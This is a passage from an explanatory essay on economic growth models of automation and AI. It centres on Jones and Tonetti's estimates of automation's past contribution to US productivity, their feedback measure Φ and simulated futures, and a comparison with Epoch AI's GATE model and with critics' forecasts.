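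Ord also shows that the usual equations leave out an intermediate possibility. They make the speed of progress proportional to capability raised to some power, so either growth is at most exponential or capability reaches infinity at a finite date. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm, the growth rate rises forever but capability never becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

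The difference may matter less for an economy than it seems, because physics rules out infinite output. How long an acceleration can last depends more on the generation time. Ord expects the fastest phase to end when companies can no longer shorten it. The limit may be the time to train and test a model for software, while for chips it includes the time to build and equip a factory, which better algorithms alone can't reduce to days.

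## What the models predict when fitted to data

Models of feedback show which values of σ and which pace of automation would make growth explode, but not which values to expect. Jones and Tonetti take their values from history, using a task model to work out the sources of US productivity growth since 1950, and then run the model forward. They call their numbers preliminary, and revised the paper in March and May 2026.

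### Where past productivity growth came from

As in Jones and Liu's model, a firm saves nothing at the moment it switches a task to a machine, and all of the saving comes later, as the machine gets cheaper. Suppose people do a task for $100, and a machine that could do it for $120 gets 3.6% cheaper every year. After five years the costs are equal and the firm switches. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the task for $69, while people would still cost $100 if their wages and skill had not changed.

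The amount of growth credited to automation therefore depends partly on how its contribution is defined. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Google contributed almost nothing if only its first year counts, but a great deal if everything it has done since counts too. Similarly, automation contributes nothing if only the moment when a task is automated counts.

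This result assumes that firms switch to machines as soon as machines cost no more than people. If firms adopt machines in bundles, as Gans and Goldfarb expect, or if a new AI system is far cheaper than people when it comes out, the switch itself raises productivity. The accounting would then wrongly attribute that gain to later improvements in machines.

Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

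TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people).

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus gains not tied to particular tasks, such as higher-quality products. Machines add to this only to the extent that they improve faster than people, and in proportion to the capital share, which measures the weight of the tasks machines do.

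For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the March version breaks annual growth down as 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, after rounding. The 3.6% is the machines' lead, meaning that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This lead accounts for all of the growth. It was at least 3.2 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

A baseline near zero is less surprising given that official statistics have already deducted the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti also compare a graduate today with a graduate in 1950, both without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

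### How they measured automation

The baseline is labour-augmenting productivity growth (2.3% a year) minus automation's contribution, x/(1 − σ), which is 2.4% when σ is 0.3. The baseline and automation's contribution therefore both depend on x, the pace of automation, which no official statistics record.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 essential tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. They then used it to estimate what percentage of each task machines did in each decade. The automated share β is the unweighted average of these percentages across the tasks.

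| Private business | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share β | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |

These figures imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, with little change from one period to the next. But the figures are hard to check. If the true pace had been half as fast, machines would do 64% of tasks today instead of 81%, and it is hard to say which number better describes an economy of hospitals, shops and building sites. The exercise is also provisional. The published instructions for the car industry mistakenly refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

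They also assume that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which suggests that machines first take over work that people are slow at. When tasks are complements, that work also absorbs the most labour. Long calculations by hand are a good example. The assumption is less convincing where firms automate small, convenient tasks first. If the newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average, the baseline would change as if x were halved.

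### If automation had stopped in 1950

To measure automation's importance over a longer period, Jones and Tonetti consider a scenario in which machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that the capital share in private business would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing, and the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

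The next table gives this loss for different values of σ. The last two columns give the smallest lead of machines over people that fits the data at σ = 0.3, first with x as measured, then with x halved.

| Sector and year of the freeze | Lost TFP growth at σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | Machines' lead, points a year | Lead if x is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
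| Agriculture, 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Computers, 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software, 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% | 3.8 | −1.0 |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The losses are smaller for most single industries partly because the freeze starts in 1987, which leaves less time for the capital share to shrink. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

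The result holds for a wide range of σ but not for a slower pace of automation. With x halved, the lead of machines over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points. Multiplied by a capital share of 35%, that is about 0.04 points of growth a year out of 1.2, so the freeze might have barely reduced growth. Jones and Tonetti leave this part of their table blank. All of these figures are lower bounds, so with a slower pace the data would no longer show that automation was important, but they would not rule it out.

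The 87% is also not automation's share of a total that adds up to 100%, because past growth needed both automation and machines that improved faster than people. If machines had kept taking over tasks but improved no faster than people, TFP growth would have been −0.1%, a loss of more than 100%. The calculation also holds the pace of improvement fixed, but researchers who could not automate new tasks would presumably have worked harder on making people better at them.

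### The feedback measure Φ

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research. A constant fraction of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Research uses the same goods and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too.

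They measure the strength of this loop with Φ. If output rises by 1%, the loop eventually raises it by a further Φ%. Their value for private business comes from the following steps:

- Research rises by 1%, but ideas are getting harder to find, so the stock of ideas grows by only 0.33%.
- These ideas make machines 1.38% better and people 0.17% better.
- With a long-run capital share of 36%, and after reinvestment, the better machines raise output by 0.78%. The better workers add 0.17%.

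The total, Φ, is about 0.95, so each round of feedback is slightly smaller than the one before. With population growth of 1% a year, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times 1%, or 19% a year, but the economy takes centuries to approach that rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes.

A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to settle which case applies. In the same calculation, a long-run capital share of 38% instead of 36% would bring Φ to 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. In the January version, Φ was above 1. But the forecasts for the next few decades hardly depend on whether Φ is above or below 1. Forecast output in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above trend in the March version.

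Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut that relates Φ to past data:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

With their values of 0.5% for people and 3% for total output, the shortcut gives:

| Pace of automation x | Φ at σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured pace) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
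| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These values are rough, because a different σ would also change how the rest of the model fits the past. But Φ is below 1 in every column at half the measured pace and above 1 in every column at the computer industry's pace, so over this range the pace of automation matters more than σ.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. For each, they consider three cases, in which people keep 3% of tasks forever, keep a share that shrinks towards zero, or eventually lose every task.

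| | AI continues the past | The whole economy becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 1.13 times in 2060 | 2.4 times in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks forever | growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | the same, but much sooner |
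| If people's share shrinks towards zero | growth rises slowly towards 19% | infinite income before 2060 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not before about 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |

(The two figures for slow growth don't quite fit together. If growth rose steadily and reached 2.5% only in 2075, income in 2060 would be about 7% above trend, not 13%.)

The ceiling on output explains why, in the first future, automating the last 3% of tasks or not makes no visible difference for 75 years. If machines went from doing 81% of tasks to 97% and became infinitely good at them, output could rise to about 18 times its present level, and somewhat further as people got better at the remaining tasks. Seventy-five years of growth at 2% to 3% raises income only about sixfold, so the economy is still far below the ceiling. In the second future, income reaches 13 times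 its 2020 level by 2050. Growth then collapses or explodes within a few years, depending on whether the last 3% of tasks are automated.

Even the explosion is slower than Φ alone would imply. A simple equation with a starting growth rate of 4.2% and a Φ of 2.06 reaches infinity after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years, because unautomated tasks hold back output until nearly all tasks are automated.

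Part of the acceleration in the slower future has little to do with AI. The model matches past data only with an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, which might come partly from resources going to the wrong firms. Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade to zero. If the pace of automation stayed the same, that alone would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth, about as much as the whole rise from 2% to 2.5%. If the drag persisted, growth might barely accelerate.

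Later revisions raised growth in the fast scenario and barely changed the slow one. In Jones's May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and income in 2050 is 23.5 times what steady 2% growth would give, up from 7.4 times in an earlier draft. Because the forecast changed so much, it is mainly useful for showing how a growth explosion would unfold, rather than for predicting when it would happen.

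### Why GATE predicts faster growth

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, also treats tasks as complements, but its projected growth can become far faster within a few decades. Jones and Tonetti list it among the models that show how automation could make growth explode. Users can change its assumptions on a website, so it produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

The models differ mainly in what drives the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti fit it to seventy years of data on all kinds of machines. In GATE, it depends on computing power and better algorithms, both of which have grown much faster than the economy. Suppose the hardest task left to people needs a million times as much effective computing power as the easiest, and the other tasks are spread evenly over the 20 doublings in between. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, roughly its recent rate, machines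 can do everything after six years. They become able to do 17% of the remaining tasks in the first year, ten times the historical pace. If effective computing power only doubles each year, full automation takes 20 years.

Whether computing power keeps growing that fast depends on investment. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output. In GATE, investors decide how much to spend, and the prospect of automating valuable work gives them a reason to spend far more. Investment also affects how fast the whole economy can grow. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy that invests 20% of its output can grow by 30% a year only if each unit of capital produces 4.4 times as much output as it does in Jones and Tonetti's starting year. If it invests 40%, each unit has to produce only 2.2 times as much.

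A higher σ could explain only a small part of the gap. For a given pace of automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases automation's contribution to growth by 40%. Raising the pace from 1.7% to 17% increases it tenfold, at least until capital becomes scarce. Two models in which weak links limit output can therefore produce very different forecasts for the next twenty years, because machines remove those weak links ten times faster in one of them.

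In GATE, the amount of computing power needed to automate the hardest tasks is largely a guess, because nobody has measured how much it would take to do something like run a kindergarten class. Jones and Tonetti can at least compare their pace of automation with past growth. Having enough computing power also doesn't mean that firms have bought the robots or changed how they work.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

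Coey contrasts AI researchers and company heads, who expect large effects within decades or even years, with the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is only 4% above trend in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects the data behind it. Earlier machines each did one job, so automating the next task meant inventing another machine. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Since then, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly in METR's tests. Bayesian Investor expects physical work to follow, because robots now mainly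 need more training data, computing power and ordinary engineering.

The point about the data is strong, because a trend estimated before a technology spreads can't show what that technology will do. Jones and Tonetti's own figures also contain a hint of change, as automation in the software industry has sped up substantially. But in private business overall, automation has slowed slightly since 2000, despite the internet.

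The inference from cognitive to physical work is much less secure. Progress on long computer tasks is weak evidence of how soon a robot could care for a confused patient at night. For people to be left with only 1% of tasks by 2030, as forecast, machines would also have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, twenty times the historical rate. Even if machines could do all of those tasks by 2030, firms would need time to build and install the machines.

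Jones bases his answer on how slowly earlier technologies changed the economy. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed they could work. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and political systems also have to adapt and may be weak links too.

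Jones also points to 150 years of growth at about 2% a year. Electric light, antibiotics, engines and the internet did not raise that rate, and perhaps it would have fallen without them. AI could be the next such invention. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and is not confident in it. In the 2026 essay, Jones writes that growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

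Jones and Tonetti's model reproduces 150 years of steady growth and still predicts an acceleration, so that history does not rule one out. The examples of slow adoption are better evidence against an acceleration, though they come mostly from technologies that needed new equipment in every workplace. AI systems that work through existing computers could spread faster, at least in office work.

AI could cause harm quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. Jones argues in the same essay that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link is enough to do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system long before AI had automated most of the economy.

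The fast simulation predicts that income per person will be growing by about 5% a year by 2026. US labour productivity has grown by only 2.1% a year since 2019, which is already evidence against the simulation's timing, though growth could still accelerate later than it assumes. The slow simulation fits recent growth well, but so would any model in which the acceleration has not started yet.

Measuring the automated share would not quickly distinguish the two paces either. Starting from 81% in 2023, the share would reach 83% by 2030 at the pace of private business and 86% at the pace of the computer industry. The present ChatGPT estimates are far too imprecise to detect a three-point difference. The pace that Bayesian Investor predicts would be easy to detect, because people would have almost no essential tasks left by 2030.
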